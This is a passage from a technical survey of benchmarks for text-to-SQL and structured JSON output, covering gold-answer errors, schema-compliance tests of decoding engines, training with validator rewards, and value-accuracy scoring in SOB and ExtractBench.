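The samples are small. The 121 Spider 2.0 examples are the ones with public gold queries, not a random sample of the 547, and the error rate of BIRD's private test set is unknown. The correlation of 0.32 across 16 systems has a rough 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 0.7, and it reflects both corrected answers and clearer questions. The ranking with only the SQL corrected had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected questions, so the clearer wording evidently affected the ranking too.

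### What the benchmark teams changed

Neither team appears to have replied to the audit directly, but both had revised their benchmarks before it came out. The BIRD Team cleaned the development set in September 2023, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35 to 49.15 percent. On 6 November 2025, the BIRD Team (2025) released another version with clearer questions, revised evidence and corrected SQL. Jin and colleagues audited the first version of Mini-Dev, so their 52.8 percent error rate does not apply to the new release, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of it.

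Jin and colleagues audited Spider 2.0's gold queries as they stood on 20 August 2025. XLANG Lab updated the queries on 29 October, when it also fixed a fault in the scoring programs and recalculated the affected scores. The 90.31 percent at the top of the Snow leaderboard therefore comes from a later answer key than the one Jin and colleagues audited. According to Liu and colleagues, whose team includes three of Spider 2.0's creators, the answers keep changing because each task originally had one gold query, but as more teams submitted results, the maintainers found that many tasks have several valid queries with different correct results.

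## JSONSchemaBench: whether output fits a schema

Text-to-SQL scores depend on gold answers, many of which were wrong. JSONSchemaBench needs no gold answers because it tests only schema compliance, and the schema contains every rule that the validator applies. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark in early 2025, mainly to compare decoding engines, the programs that perform constrained decoding, and its results are much less informative about language models.

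### A schema and two objects

This schema describes a simplified version of the Acme invoice:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_number": {"type": "string"},
    "total_amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["invoice_number", "total_amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Words such as `required` and `minimum` are keywords, and each one states a rule. Suppose a validator receives these two objects:

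- **A:** `{"invoice_number": "12345", "total_amount": 500}`
- **B:** `{"invoice_number": 12345, "total_amount": -500, "note": "paid"}`

Both parse, so the validator goes on to the rules.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The output is an object | pass | pass |
| Both required fields are present | pass | pass |
| The invoice number is a string | pass | fail: 12345 has no quotation marks |
| The total is a number and at least 0 | pass | fail: −500 is too low |
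| There are no other fields | pass | fail: `note` is not in the schema |

Object A complies and B does not. One broken rule would have been enough to fail it.

### Ten sets of real schemas

JSONSchemaBench has 9,558 schemas that developers wrote for real software. Geng and colleagues removed duplicates, schemas with no meaningful rules, and schemas that depend on other files on the web. They divided the GitHub schemas by number of fields.

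| Set | Schemas | Median fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlaiveAI | 1,707 | 21 | function signatures, which list the inputs of a tool that a model can call |
| GitHub Trivial | 444 | 6 | fewer than 10 fields |
| GitHub Easy | 1,943 | 18 | 10 to 30 fields |
| GitHub Medium | 1,976 | 51 | 30 to 100 fields |
| GitHub Hard | 1,240 | 175 | 100 to 500 fields |
| GitHub Ultra | 164 | 694 | more than 500 fields |
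| Snowplow | 403 | 37 | events for analytics software |
| Kubernetes | 1,064 | 41 | settings for a system that runs software across many machines |
| Washington Post | 125 | 44 | the newspaper's own data format |
| JSON Schema Store | 492 | 155 | a public collection of schemas |

The experiments left out GitHub Trivial as too easy and GitHub Ultra as too hard, although both remain in the benchmark.

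For each schema, the model receives a short instruction, two worked examples and the schema itself, and must write an object that fits. The model has no source document, so it can invent the values. The Python library jsonschema validates the result. The engine has 40 seconds to process the schema and another 40 to finish the object.

Four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) ran with the same very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so differences between their scores come from the engines. OpenAI's and Google's built-in engines work only with the companies' own models, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

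### Coverage and compliance rate

An engine can fail by rejecting a schema or by accepting it and then not producing a valid object. Geng and colleagues measure these separately:

- **Declared coverage** is the share of schemas that the engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- **Empirical coverage** is the share for which the model, running with the engine, produces an object that complies with the schema.
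- **Compliance rate** is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how reliable the engine is on the schemas it accepts.

Guidance accepted 60 percent of the 1,240 schemas in GitHub Hard, or about 740. The model produced a valid object for 41 percent of the 1,240, or about 510. The compliance rate is the second percentage divided by the first, or 0.69 when calculated before rounding. For the other 230 or so accepted schemas, the output was invalid or the time ran out.

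| Engine on GitHub Hard | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 13% | 0.13 |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 0.69 |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 0.63 |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 0.41 |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 1.00 |

OpenAI's engine accepted only 9 percent of the schemas, but its output fit all of those. A developer whose schema it rejects gets an error immediately and can simplify the schema. Guidance produced valid objects for more than four times as many schemas, but a developer relying on it would have to check every output. The better choice depends on whether the developer can change the schema. Outlines scored low mostly because of timeouts. It could take up to 10 minutes to process some schemas that limit array length or list many permitted values.

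Engines improve compliance only slightly on simple schemas. On the GlaiveAI function signatures, the 1B model complied 90 percent of the time without an engine and 93 to 96 percent of the time with the open-source engines. Without an engine, its compliance fell to 65 percent on GitHub Easy, 38 percent on GitHub Medium and 13 percent on GitHub Hard.

The engine versions date from October to December 2024, so the table is a poor guide to which engine to use now. Empirical coverage also only approximates what Geng and colleagues call true coverage, which is whether an engine permits every object that fits the schema and blocks every object that does not. True coverage is hard to measure because a schema usually has infinitely many valid objects, and the experiment tests only one per schema.

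### Engines that are too strict or too loose

The JSON Schema Test Suite gives a closer estimate of true coverage. The maintainers of JSON Schema wrote it by hand to check validators. Each test case pairs one schema with several JSON values, marked as valid or invalid. Geng and colleagues used it to test engines without running a model. They split each value into tokens and fed these to the engine one by one, as if a model had chosen them. An engine passes a test case if it accepts every valid value in full and blocks every invalid one.

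The schema `{"maxItems": 2}` has only one rule, which limits arrays to two items. An engine that permits `[1, 2, 3]` is under-constrained, meaning it allows something the schema forbids. The string `"hello"` is valid because the limit applies only to arrays and the schema does not require an array. An engine that allows only arrays, and so blocks the string, is over-constrained.

The suite groups its cases into 45 categories, most of which cover a single keyword. The next table omits two because they involve optional rules or schemas stored elsewhere on the web. For each engine, it shows how many of the other 43 categories had at least one failure of each type.

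| Failure | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the schema | 25 | 37 | 42 | 3 |
| Over-constrained | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Under-constrained | 1 | 7 | 8 | 38 |

XGrammar rejected almost nothing but was under-constrained in 38 categories, whereas Guidance was under-constrained in one. At the time, XGrammar did not enforce limits on the length of strings or arrays, so output met such a limit only if the model happened to stay within it. This fits XGrammar's results on GitHub Hard, where it had the highest declared coverage of any engine but a compliance rate of 0.41.

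Under-constraining can be a reasonable choice, since a capable model often obeys the ignored rule anyway and the developer at least gets an output. It becomes a problem when the engine ignores a rule without warning the developer. An over-constrained engine is harder to catch because all of its output is valid. If it blocks the correct answer, the model has to give a different one.

Scores on the suite do not predict results on real schemas very well, because the suite weights rare keywords as heavily as common ones. About 7,500 of the schemas that Geng and colleagues collected use `required`, but only 23 use `contains`.

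### How to measure speed

An engine takes time to convert the schema into a grammar, a step called compilation, and to compute each mask. JSONSchemaBench records three times:

- **Grammar compilation time** is how long the conversion takes.
- **Time to first token** is the wait from the start of the request until the first token appears. It includes any compilation that delays the output.
- **Time per output token** is the average for each token after the first.

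The total time is roughly the time to first token plus the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. These are the median results on GitHub Medium for Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than in the coverage test, on a single Nvidia A100 chip:

| Engine | Compilation | First token | Per token | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 s | 16.7 ms | 142 | 2.6 s |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 0.54 s | 7.6 ms | 100 | 1.3 s |
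| llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 0.30 s | 29.1 ms | 88 | 2.9 s |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 8.38 s | 46.6 ms | 85 | 12.2 s |

Guidance takes 0.54 seconds plus 100 × 7.6 milliseconds, or 1.3 seconds, which is half the time of the model alone. It can be faster than using no engine because it skips running the model when only one continuation is legal. For example, once the model has opened an object whose first field must be `invoice_number`, the engine writes the field name. About 31 of the 100 tokens were written this way. Part of the speedup also comes from shorter output, since the model alone wrote 42 more tokens.

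Geng and colleagues compared the engines' times only on schemas that all the engines could handle. Otherwise, an engine that accepts only short, simple schemas would look fast because it would be timed only on easy ones.

### Faster engines in 2026

Slow compilation matters most for agents. Each request to an agent may offer different tools, each with its own schema, so an engine can rarely reuse a whole compiled grammar. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests that each drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. The engine could not reuse any complete grammar, but 95.6 percent of the parts had appeared in earlier requests.

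XGrammar-2 uses this by storing the masks for each part and reusing them when the same part appears in a later request. It also delays most of the work until the output needs a particular mask. For repetition rules such as "at most 10,000 characters", a simple engine needs a separate state for every possible count, whereas XGrammar-2 uses a few states and a counter.

To see how much each change helped, the developers added them one at a time and measured the results on JSONSchemaBench:

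| Version | Preparation per schema | Time to compute a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Basic engine | 4,960 ms | 46 µs |
| + delayed compilation | 612 ms | 722 µs |
| + reuse of parts | 535 ms | 334 µs |
| + compressed repetition | 5.4 ms | 126 µs |

Preparation became about 900 times as fast, mostly because a few schemas with large repetition limits had been extremely slow. Computing a mask now takes 126 microseconds, which is nearly three times as long as in the basic engine but under 1 percent of the 17 milliseconds that Llama 3.1 8B needed for a token in the earlier test. In a complete system, XGrammar-2 was at most 6 percent slower than generation without constraints.

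The *XGrammar-2* experiments also show that a call can fit its schema and still be wrong. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call the right tool with the right inputs, Llama 3.2 1B's calls fitted the schema 22 percent of the time without the engine and 100 percent with it, but the share of correct calls rose only from 6 to 33 percent. For the 3B version, correct calls rose from 33 to 78 percent, compared with 46 percent for Llama 3.1 70B without an engine. Small models evidently lose many points to formatting errors that an engine can prevent.

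These results cover speed and fairly simple tool calls. Li and colleagues did not repeat the coverage test, so the results do not show how many of the GitHub Hard schemas the new engine accepts and enforces.

Other researchers are trying to compute the mask faster. The simplest method uses a parser to check every token in the vocabulary, which for some models means more than 260,000 tokens. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) work out in advance which situations the parser can be in and the mask for each. The engine then needs only one lookup per step, however large the vocabulary. This made computing masks up to 30 times as fast for JSON with a schema, but complicated grammars take a long time to prepare.

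A faster mask does not help when the model reaches its token limit before it closes the object. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) address this by estimating, at each point, how many tokens the shortest valid ending needs. Suppose 20 tokens remain and the model is about to start a new line item on an invoice. If finishing that item and closing the object takes at least 25 tokens, the decoder blocks the item and the model has to end the list. Collura and colleagues prove that the decoder always returns valid output if the estimate at the start is within the limit. The object may still be incomplete, because an invoice with a missing line item can fit the schema.

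### What the main providers accept now

The leading AI companies support only part of JSON Schema, though they support more of it than when the benchmark came out. In late 2024, OpenAI's engine could not enforce string patterns, number ranges or limits on array length. OpenAI's documentation from August 2026 lists all three as supported. Anthropic was not in the comparison because it launched its feature only in November 2025, and it added support for more complex schemas in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced several additions in November 2025, including number ranges and recursive schemas, which refer to themselves (for example, a schema for a comment whose replies are also comments).

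| Feature | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | Google, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a number | yes | no | yes |
| Length of an array | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | not in the announcement |
| Length of a string | not on the list | no | not in the announcement |
| Pattern for a string | yes | simple patterns | not in the announcement |
| Recursive schema | yes | no | yes |
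| Optional fields | no, but a field can be null | yes | not in the announcement |

The invoice schema at the start of this section would work with OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's would return an error because of `"minimum": 0`, unless one of Anthropic's libraries had removed the limit first. OpenAI also returns an error for schemas it does not support. Google's interface silently ignores keywords it does not know, according to a February 2026 comparison by dottxt, which makes Outlines and competes with all three companies. If so, Google's engine is under-constrained by design, and developers need to validate its output separately.

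OpenAI presumably covers more of JSONSchemaBench today than in 2024, but some of its restrictions would still exclude many of the schemas. Every field must be required, every object must forbid extra fields, and a schema can have at most 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. Real schemas often have optional fields. A developer can usually rewrite a schema to fit, for example by making an optional field required but nullable, though this changes the schema slightly.

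Anthropic warns that the first request with a new schema takes longer because the grammar has to compile. The company then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

### SchemaBench: testing and training the models

JSONSchemaBench holds the model fixed and varies the engine. SchemaBench does nearly the opposite and tests how well different models follow a schema without an engine. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and the JSON Schema Store. They discarded those with broken links or invalid syntax, which left 40,706. Of these, 36,960 are for training and 3,746 for testing. There are three kinds of task:

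- **Complex schema:** The model writes any object that fits a schema with nested references and conditions, much as in JSONSchemaBench.
- **Custom formats:** A field's description contains an instruction in plain language, such as to encode the words "penguin dog cat" in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The validator has an extra rule with the expected value or pattern, so this task checks some content as well as form.
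- **Escape translation:** The model has to copy a string full of special characters into a field. JSON uses the backslash as a signal, so a real backslash needs a second one in front of it. The file path `D:\logs` must appear as `"D:\\logs"`, and with a single backslash the whole object fails to parse.

Lu and colleagues then used the validator to train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts and learns from a reward for each one. They chose this over the common approach of showing a model correct examples because they had difficulty obtaining enough valid objects for complicated schemas.

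A reward of 1 for a valid object and 0 for anything else gives the model little to learn from, since an object with one missing bracket earns the same as nonsense. Their validator therefore awards the share of the output's tokens that are correct. With K attempts at a task and a reward r(yᵢ) for attempt i, the training signal is

**Aᵢ = r(yᵢ) − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ r(yⱼ)**

where the sum runs over the other attempts. Suppose four attempts earn 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average of the last three is 0.4, so the first has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and training makes similar outputs more likely. The last attempt has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.47, which makes similar outputs less likely. A second reward comes from a separate reward model. The model also learns to write short comments about the structure before each field, which the validator ignores.

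| Share of valid outputs | Complex schema | Custom formats | Escape translation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 62% | 37% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 33% | 12% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on examples | 75% | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the validator | 90% | 79% | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with XGrammar | 21% | 3% | 3% | 8% |

Training with the validator more than doubled the small model's score and put it well above GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. The training and test schemas come from the same sources, so some of the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of schema. On live tool-calling tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, the trained model's score rose from 24 to 70 percent. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, however, training with the validator gave 57 percent on the same tasks, compared with 64 percent for training on examples.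 The 8B model's score on school mathematics with answers in JSON also fell, from 95.9 to 90.9 percent.

Constrained decoding did worse than using no engine, because the server rejected most of the schemas as unsupported and returned nothing. In JSONSchemaBench, XGrammar had accepted 69 percent of the GitHub Hard schemas. The difference may come from the schemas or from vLLM, the software in which Lu and colleagues ran the engine. Either way, constrained decoding's guarantee is useful only for schemas that the whole system accepts.

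### json-mode-eval

Before these large collections, a common test was json-mode-eval, a Nous Research dataset of only 100 samples. Lu and colleagues found its schemas much simpler than those in their own SchemaBench. Schemas in json-mode-eval have an average length of 451 and about 4 levels of nesting, against 35,515 and 17 in SchemaBench's complex-schema task. Basic keywords such as `type` and `properties` make up 94 percent of the keywords in json-mode-eval, and none of its schemas refers to another part of itself.

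With 100 samples, a model that succeeds on 95 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 89 to 98 percent, so two engines or models that differ by three or four points on json-mode-eval may be equally good. A perfect score is also weak evidence of success on a schema with hundreds of fields.

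## SOB and ExtractBench: whether the values in valid JSON are right

Because JSON can fit a schema and still contain wrong values, several benchmarks from 2026 compare a model's values with a gold answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, SOB, in April. When working from short passages of text, the 21 models it tested almost always produced JSON that fitted the schema, but even the best got about one value in six wrong.

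### Flattening an object into paths

SOB takes 5,000 of its records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from pages of PDF documents and 115 from recorded meetings. The model always receives text, because OCR software has already converted the pages and people have transcribed the meetings. A model's skill at reading images or understanding speech therefore does not affect its score.

Each record has a source text, a question and a JSON Schema. In one record, two passages describe the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito, and the question is whether they have the same nationality. This is the gold answer, without the text of the explanation:

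```json
{
  "directors": [
    {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
    {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "Italian"}
  ],
  "are_same_nationality": false,
  "reasoning": "(a short explanation)"
}
```

The validator flattens the gold answer and the model's answer into lists that pair each leaf value with its path, the route to that value from the top of the object. It numbers array items from 0.

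| Path | Gold value |
|---|---|
| `directors.0.name` | Hal Ashby |
| `directors.0.nationality` | American |
| `directors.1.name` | Ciro Ippolito |
| `directors.1.nationality` | Italian |
| `are_same_nationality` | false |
| `reasoning` | (a short explanation) |

Value accuracy is the share of gold paths where the model's answer has exactly the same value:

**value accuracy = matching gold paths / all gold paths**

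A model that writes "United States" instead of "American" and gets everything else right matches five of the six paths, or 83 percent.

SOB also has a softer score, which Singh and colleagues call faithfulness. It ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and gives partial credit for words in common:

**overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the gold value + words in the model's value)**

The score for a record is the average over all gold paths. Applying the formula to some of the values that Singh and colleagues discuss shows its limits:

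| Gold value | Model's value | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| American | American film director | 0.50 |
| American | United States | 0 |
| December 1st | First of December | 0.40 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | 0.57 |

Of the four answers, only the last contains a wrong fact, a lower age limit of 25 that the meeting never mentioned, yet it earns the most credit. Word overlap measures the closeness of long phrases reasonably well, but it is a poor test of a number or a date.

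### Invalid output scores zero

SOB sets both scores to zero if an answer does not parse or does not fit the schema, however many of its values are right. This reflects how companies use such output, since their software usually can't use an object that lacks the expected structure.

A second rule covers answers that fit the schema but have missing or extra paths. The validator calculates how well the two sets of paths agree:

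**path agreement = 2 × shared paths / (gold paths + model's paths)**

For Wikipedia records, the scores become zero if the agreement is below 0.95. Suppose a model leaves out Ciro Ippolito. Its answer has four of the six gold paths, so the agreement is 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8, and the model gets no credit for the four values it got right. A single missing value reduces the scores to zero for any record with ten or fewer gold values. The rule is less strict for PDF pages and meetings, where the validator multiplies the score by (agreement / 0.90)² when the agreement is below 0.90. Under that rule, the same answer would keep 79 percent of its score.

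### Results for 21 models

Singh and colleagues gave each model the schema in the prompt and let it write freely. The averages give more weight to records with complicated schemas.

| | Wikipedia passages | PDF pages | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the source | 919 tokens | 527 tokens | 7,373 tokens |
| Best value accuracy | 83.0% | 67.2% | 23.7% |
| Model | GLM-4.7 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
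| That model's schema compliance | 97.2% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| Most answers fully correct, any model | 52.6% | 13.0% | 0.9% or less |

On the Wikipedia passages, the median model followed the schema 97.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 followed it in 99.97 percent of records but gave a fully correct object in only 48.6 percent. Models followed the schema less reliably on other sources, with rates from 74.6 to 99.5 percent on PDF pages.

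Because invalid answers score zero, value accuracy falls both when an answer breaks the schema and when its values are wrong. Dividing it by schema compliance gives the approximate accuracy of the valid answers alone. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score on the Wikipedia passages, 69.3 percent, and met the schema only 85.8 percent of the time. Its valid answers were about 81 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for GLM-4.7's. On PDF pages, Gemma's lead comes from its almost perfect compliance. Its valid answers were about 68 percent accurate, compared with about 71 percent for those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored only 55.9 percent with invalid answers included. This calculation may overstate the accuracy of models with many invalid answers, if those were on the harder records.

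The scores on meetings are also low for more than one reason. The transcripts are long, and many of the gold values are phrases such as "Write baseline for prototype", which a model could word differently without being wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overlap score was 46.4 percent, almost twice its value accuracy of 23.7 percent. Value accuracy therefore probably understates how much of the information the model found, though the overlap score also gives credit for some wrong answers.

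Singh and colleagues turned off reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, wherever the provider allowed it. They argue that extraction is more like looking something up than solving a problem. But the Wikipedia questions come from a dataset designed to require combining facts from several passages, so reasoning might well have helped.

Interfaze, the company behind SOB, also sells one of the models it ranks, Interfaze-Beta. Its *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* now covers 29 models and ranks Interfaze-Beta eighth overall and third on value accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro now has the best value accuracy on the Wikipedia passages, 84.5 percent, and the best scores on the other two sources are unchanged. The overall ranking is a weak guide to performance on documents and meetings because the Wikipedia records carry about 93 percent of the weight in the average.

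The leaderboard is undated and includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 but no GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable model. Anyone choosing among current models would have to run the benchmark or find newer figures. Earlier progress was slow. GPT-4.1 scored 78.3 percent on value accuracy across all three sources, and GPT-5.5 scored 79.5 percent. Exact matching may be part of the reason, since it marks a correct answer wrong if the wording differs from the expected answer.

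### Two directors in swapped order

Suppose a model answers the question about the directors correctly but lists Ippolito first. SOB's validator compares "Ciro Ippolito" at `directors.0.name` with "Hal Ashby" in the gold answer. Both names and both nationalities are at the wrong paths, so only `are_same_nationality` and `reasoning` can match, and `reasoning` matches only if the explanation has exactly the same words. The correct answer therefore scores at most 2 out of 6, or 33 percent.

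Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, avoid this by aligning arrays before they score them. Their benchmark, which the company Contextual AI released in February, works in two steps:

1. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the gold items and the model's items. It pairs those that describe the same thing and lists any that are missing or extra.
2. The validator compares the fields within each pair.

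The judge would pair Ashby with Ashby and Ippolito with Ippolito, so all 6 values would count as correct.

Another benchmark named *ExtractBench*, unrelated to the first, aligns items without a judge. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published it in July 2026 for LlamaIndex, which sells document-extraction software. Their validator counts the fields that differ in each possible pair of items and chooses the pairing with the fewest total differences. In the directors example, pairing the items in order produces four differences, and pairing them crosswise produces none. The validator always gives the same score for the same input, whereas a judge can make mistakes. However, a judge can recognize that "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower.

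The next table shows the three methods applied to four versions of the answer about the directors, assuming that Contextual AI's method uses the judge for the text fields as well as the list.

| What the model does | SOB | Contextual AI | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the directors | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Writes "United States" for "American" | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6, if the judge accepts it | 5 of 6 |
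| Words the explanation differently | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Leaves out Ippolito | 0 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Singh and colleagues defend their strict rule because position is part of the task for receipt lines, speaker turns and events on a timeline. That is reasonable for a timeline, but the nationality question would have the same answer whichever director came first. The rule also counts one omission many times. If an invoice has ten line items and the model misses the first, the other nine move up one place and hardly any of their values match, even though 90 percent of the information is correct.

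A comparison that ignores order can instead accept a wrong answer. If the task is to list a company's five largest customers from largest to smallest, an aligned comparison accepts the right five in any order, as BIRD's does. Since JSON has no unordered list, the most sensible solution is to decide for each array whether order matters. A benchmark's builders could mark each array as ordered or unordered, as Singh and colleagues suggest for future versions of SOB. They could also add a field for the position, such as `rank`, so that a validator that ignores the order of the items would still check their ranking.

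### A scoring rule for each field

Order is only one of the choices that depend on the field. A wrong digit in an account number makes it useless, but a loan amount rounded to the nearest thousand may be good enough. Ferguson and colleagues therefore write the scoring rule into the schema, next to the field's type:

| Kind of field | Rule |
|---|---|
| ID or code | exact text |
| Unit or status | exact text, ignoring capital letters |
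| Text that may contain typing errors | similar spelling |
| Free text | the judge decides whether the meaning is the same |
| Count | exact number |
| Amount of money | within 0.1 percent |
| Yes or no | exact |
| Array of objects | the judge aligns the items, then each field follows its own rule |

Under the rule for amounts, 500.40 would pass for the Acme invoice's total of 500, but 505 would not. An expert can also add instructions for the judge, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equal. But someone has to choose a rule for every field, and a careless choice makes the score too strict or too lenient. The scores also depend on the judge, which comes from the same company as two of the six models in the test.

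Zhang and colleagues take a simpler approach. Their validator converts common date formats to a single one and tidies up spaces, then requires nearly all values to match exactly. A number never matches the same number written as text. Some fields on scanned forms have declared exceptions, such as accepting either false or null for a blank checkbox. A field can also have several accepted values if the document supports more than one reading.

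### Omitted values and invented ones

If an invoice has no purchase-order number but the schema has a field for one, the correct value is `null`, JSON's marker for an empty value. A model that writes `"PO-1187"` instead has invented a value. The opposite mistake is an omission, where the number is on the invoice but the model returns `null` or leaves out the field. An invented value is usually harder to notice than an omission because it looks like any other entry.

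SOB's value accuracy counts both omissions and inventions as misses. ExtractBench's validator separates them by distinguishing between a field with a value, a field set to `null` and an absent field. It records an omission when the gold answer has a value and the field is absent, and an invention when the gold answer is `null` and the model supplies a value.

Zhang and colleagues treat an absent field as `null` and report precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of expected values that the system returned correctly. A wrong value lowers both, a missing record in a list lowers only recall, and an extra record lowers only precision. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7 percent and a recall of 26.5 percent. It mostly copied values correctly but stopped long before the end of the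 lists.

They also give credit for each correct `null`, which makes scores on mostly empty forms higher than one might expect. A system that returned only nulls for a tax return with hundreds of unused fields would still get those fields right.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard applies a similar idea to tool calls. A model receives a request and a list of tools, and must write a call such as `send_invoice(customer="Acme Corp", amount=500)`. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the tests also check that the model makes no call when no tool fits, so an unnecessary call is an error, like an invented value. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 4,951 tests in the third version, including 1,000 with several turns of conversation, and describes three checks: comparing the structure of the call with a gold call, running the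 call, and comparing the state of the system after each turn with the expected state. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the structural check allows arguments in a different order but is strict about types, so `amount="500"` would fail where the tool expects a number.

### How one schema produced a 4.6 percent average

Contextual AI's ExtractBench gives models 35 PDFs directly, with 2,076 pages in total. Ferguson and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each PDF, for 210 attempts. Only 107 attempts produced JSON that parsed and fitted the schema, and the models passed 4.6 percent of the field checks.

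| Documents | Fields in the schema | Valid outputs | Field checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 credit agreements | 13 | 40 of 60 | 780 | 56.3% |
| 6 research papers | 16 | 14 of 36 | 576 | 20.8% |
| 7 résumés | 31 | 26 of 42 | 1,302 | 18.4% |
| 5 sports results | 12 | 27 of 30 | 360 | 12.5% |
| 7 company financial reports | 369 | 0 of 42 | 15,498 | 0% |
| All 35 | | 107 of 210 | 18,516 | 4.6% |

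The financial reports are a fifth of the documents but account for 84 percent of the field checks, because each field in a schema is checked once per document and their schema has 369 fields. No model produced valid output for any of them, and an invalid output fails all its fields. A model that got every other field right would have scored only 16.3 percent. The pass rate is 28.0 percent without the financial reports, and would be about 22 percent if all five kinds of document were included and counted equally.

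Counting fields also gives a list of 100 citations no more weight than a few single values. Outputs for sports results were valid 90 percent of the time but passed only 12.5 percent of the checks, because a difference in the structure of the nested athlete records can fail a whole field even when most of its values are right.

Many of the failures had little to do with reading the documents. Of the 103 invalid attempts, 41 returned nothing usable and 31 had a comma before a closing bracket, as in `{"total": 500,}`, which JavaScript allows but JSON does not. Twenty of those commas were in the 42 attempts at the financial reports. Removing them automatically might have turned nearly half of those attempts into valid JSON, although the objects could still have broken the schema. Another 20 failures came from Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per PDF, which blocked both Claude models from almost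 all the credit agreements, so both scored zero there.

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output size is the main difficulty. Credit agreements are the longest documents, at 137 pages on average, but their gold answers are short and they have the highest pass rate. A research paper has only 16 fields but may need more than 100 citations. Nesting depth, the number of containers around a value, predicted validity poorly, since sports results had the deepest schema and the most valid outputs.

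Deeper nesting may still make the values harder to get right. DeepJSONEval, a benchmark of 2,100 examples with deeply nested schemas, has a medium and a hard set. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 60.8 percent on the medium set and 47.9 percent on the hard set by the strictest measure. Its format scores were almost the same, at about 92 and 91 percent.

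LlamaIndex's benchmark shows that systems no longer all fail on large schemas. It has 370 documents totaling 4,869 pages, and 35 of them have schemas with 152 to 1,368 fields. On those 35, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 90.3 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Codex can write scripts and check its JSON before it finishes, which would catch a stray comma. The open model Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scored 87.8 percent in a single call with constrained decoding, so an agent isn't essential. Some systems still failed: Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no output for any of the 35, and Anthropic's agent Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 10.9 percent because it completed only the smallest of the schemas.

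| System, July 2026 | All documents | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 8.1 cents |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 78.9% | 27.8 cents |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% | 16.2 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 87.9% | 27.9% | 1.0 cent |

The winner is LlamaIndex's own product. Zhang and colleagues have published the documents and the scoring code, so competitors can check the result, but LlamaIndex chose the kinds of document and the scoring rules.

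They also tested whether a system can show where on the page a value came from, which would let a person check it quickly. LlamaExtract scored 84.9 percent on their combined measure of finding the right value and the right page, but only 46.4 percent when it had to mark the exact words.

### Where the gold answers come from

SOB and ExtractBench use quite different methods to create their gold answers, and those methods matter given the errors in Spider 2.0's and BIRD's answer keys.

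People wrote all the gold answers for ExtractBench. This took 67.9 hours, including 56.1 for the seven financial reports. At about eight hours per report, the method does not extend easily to thousands of documents. There were only three annotators, and the paper does not report how often they agreed.

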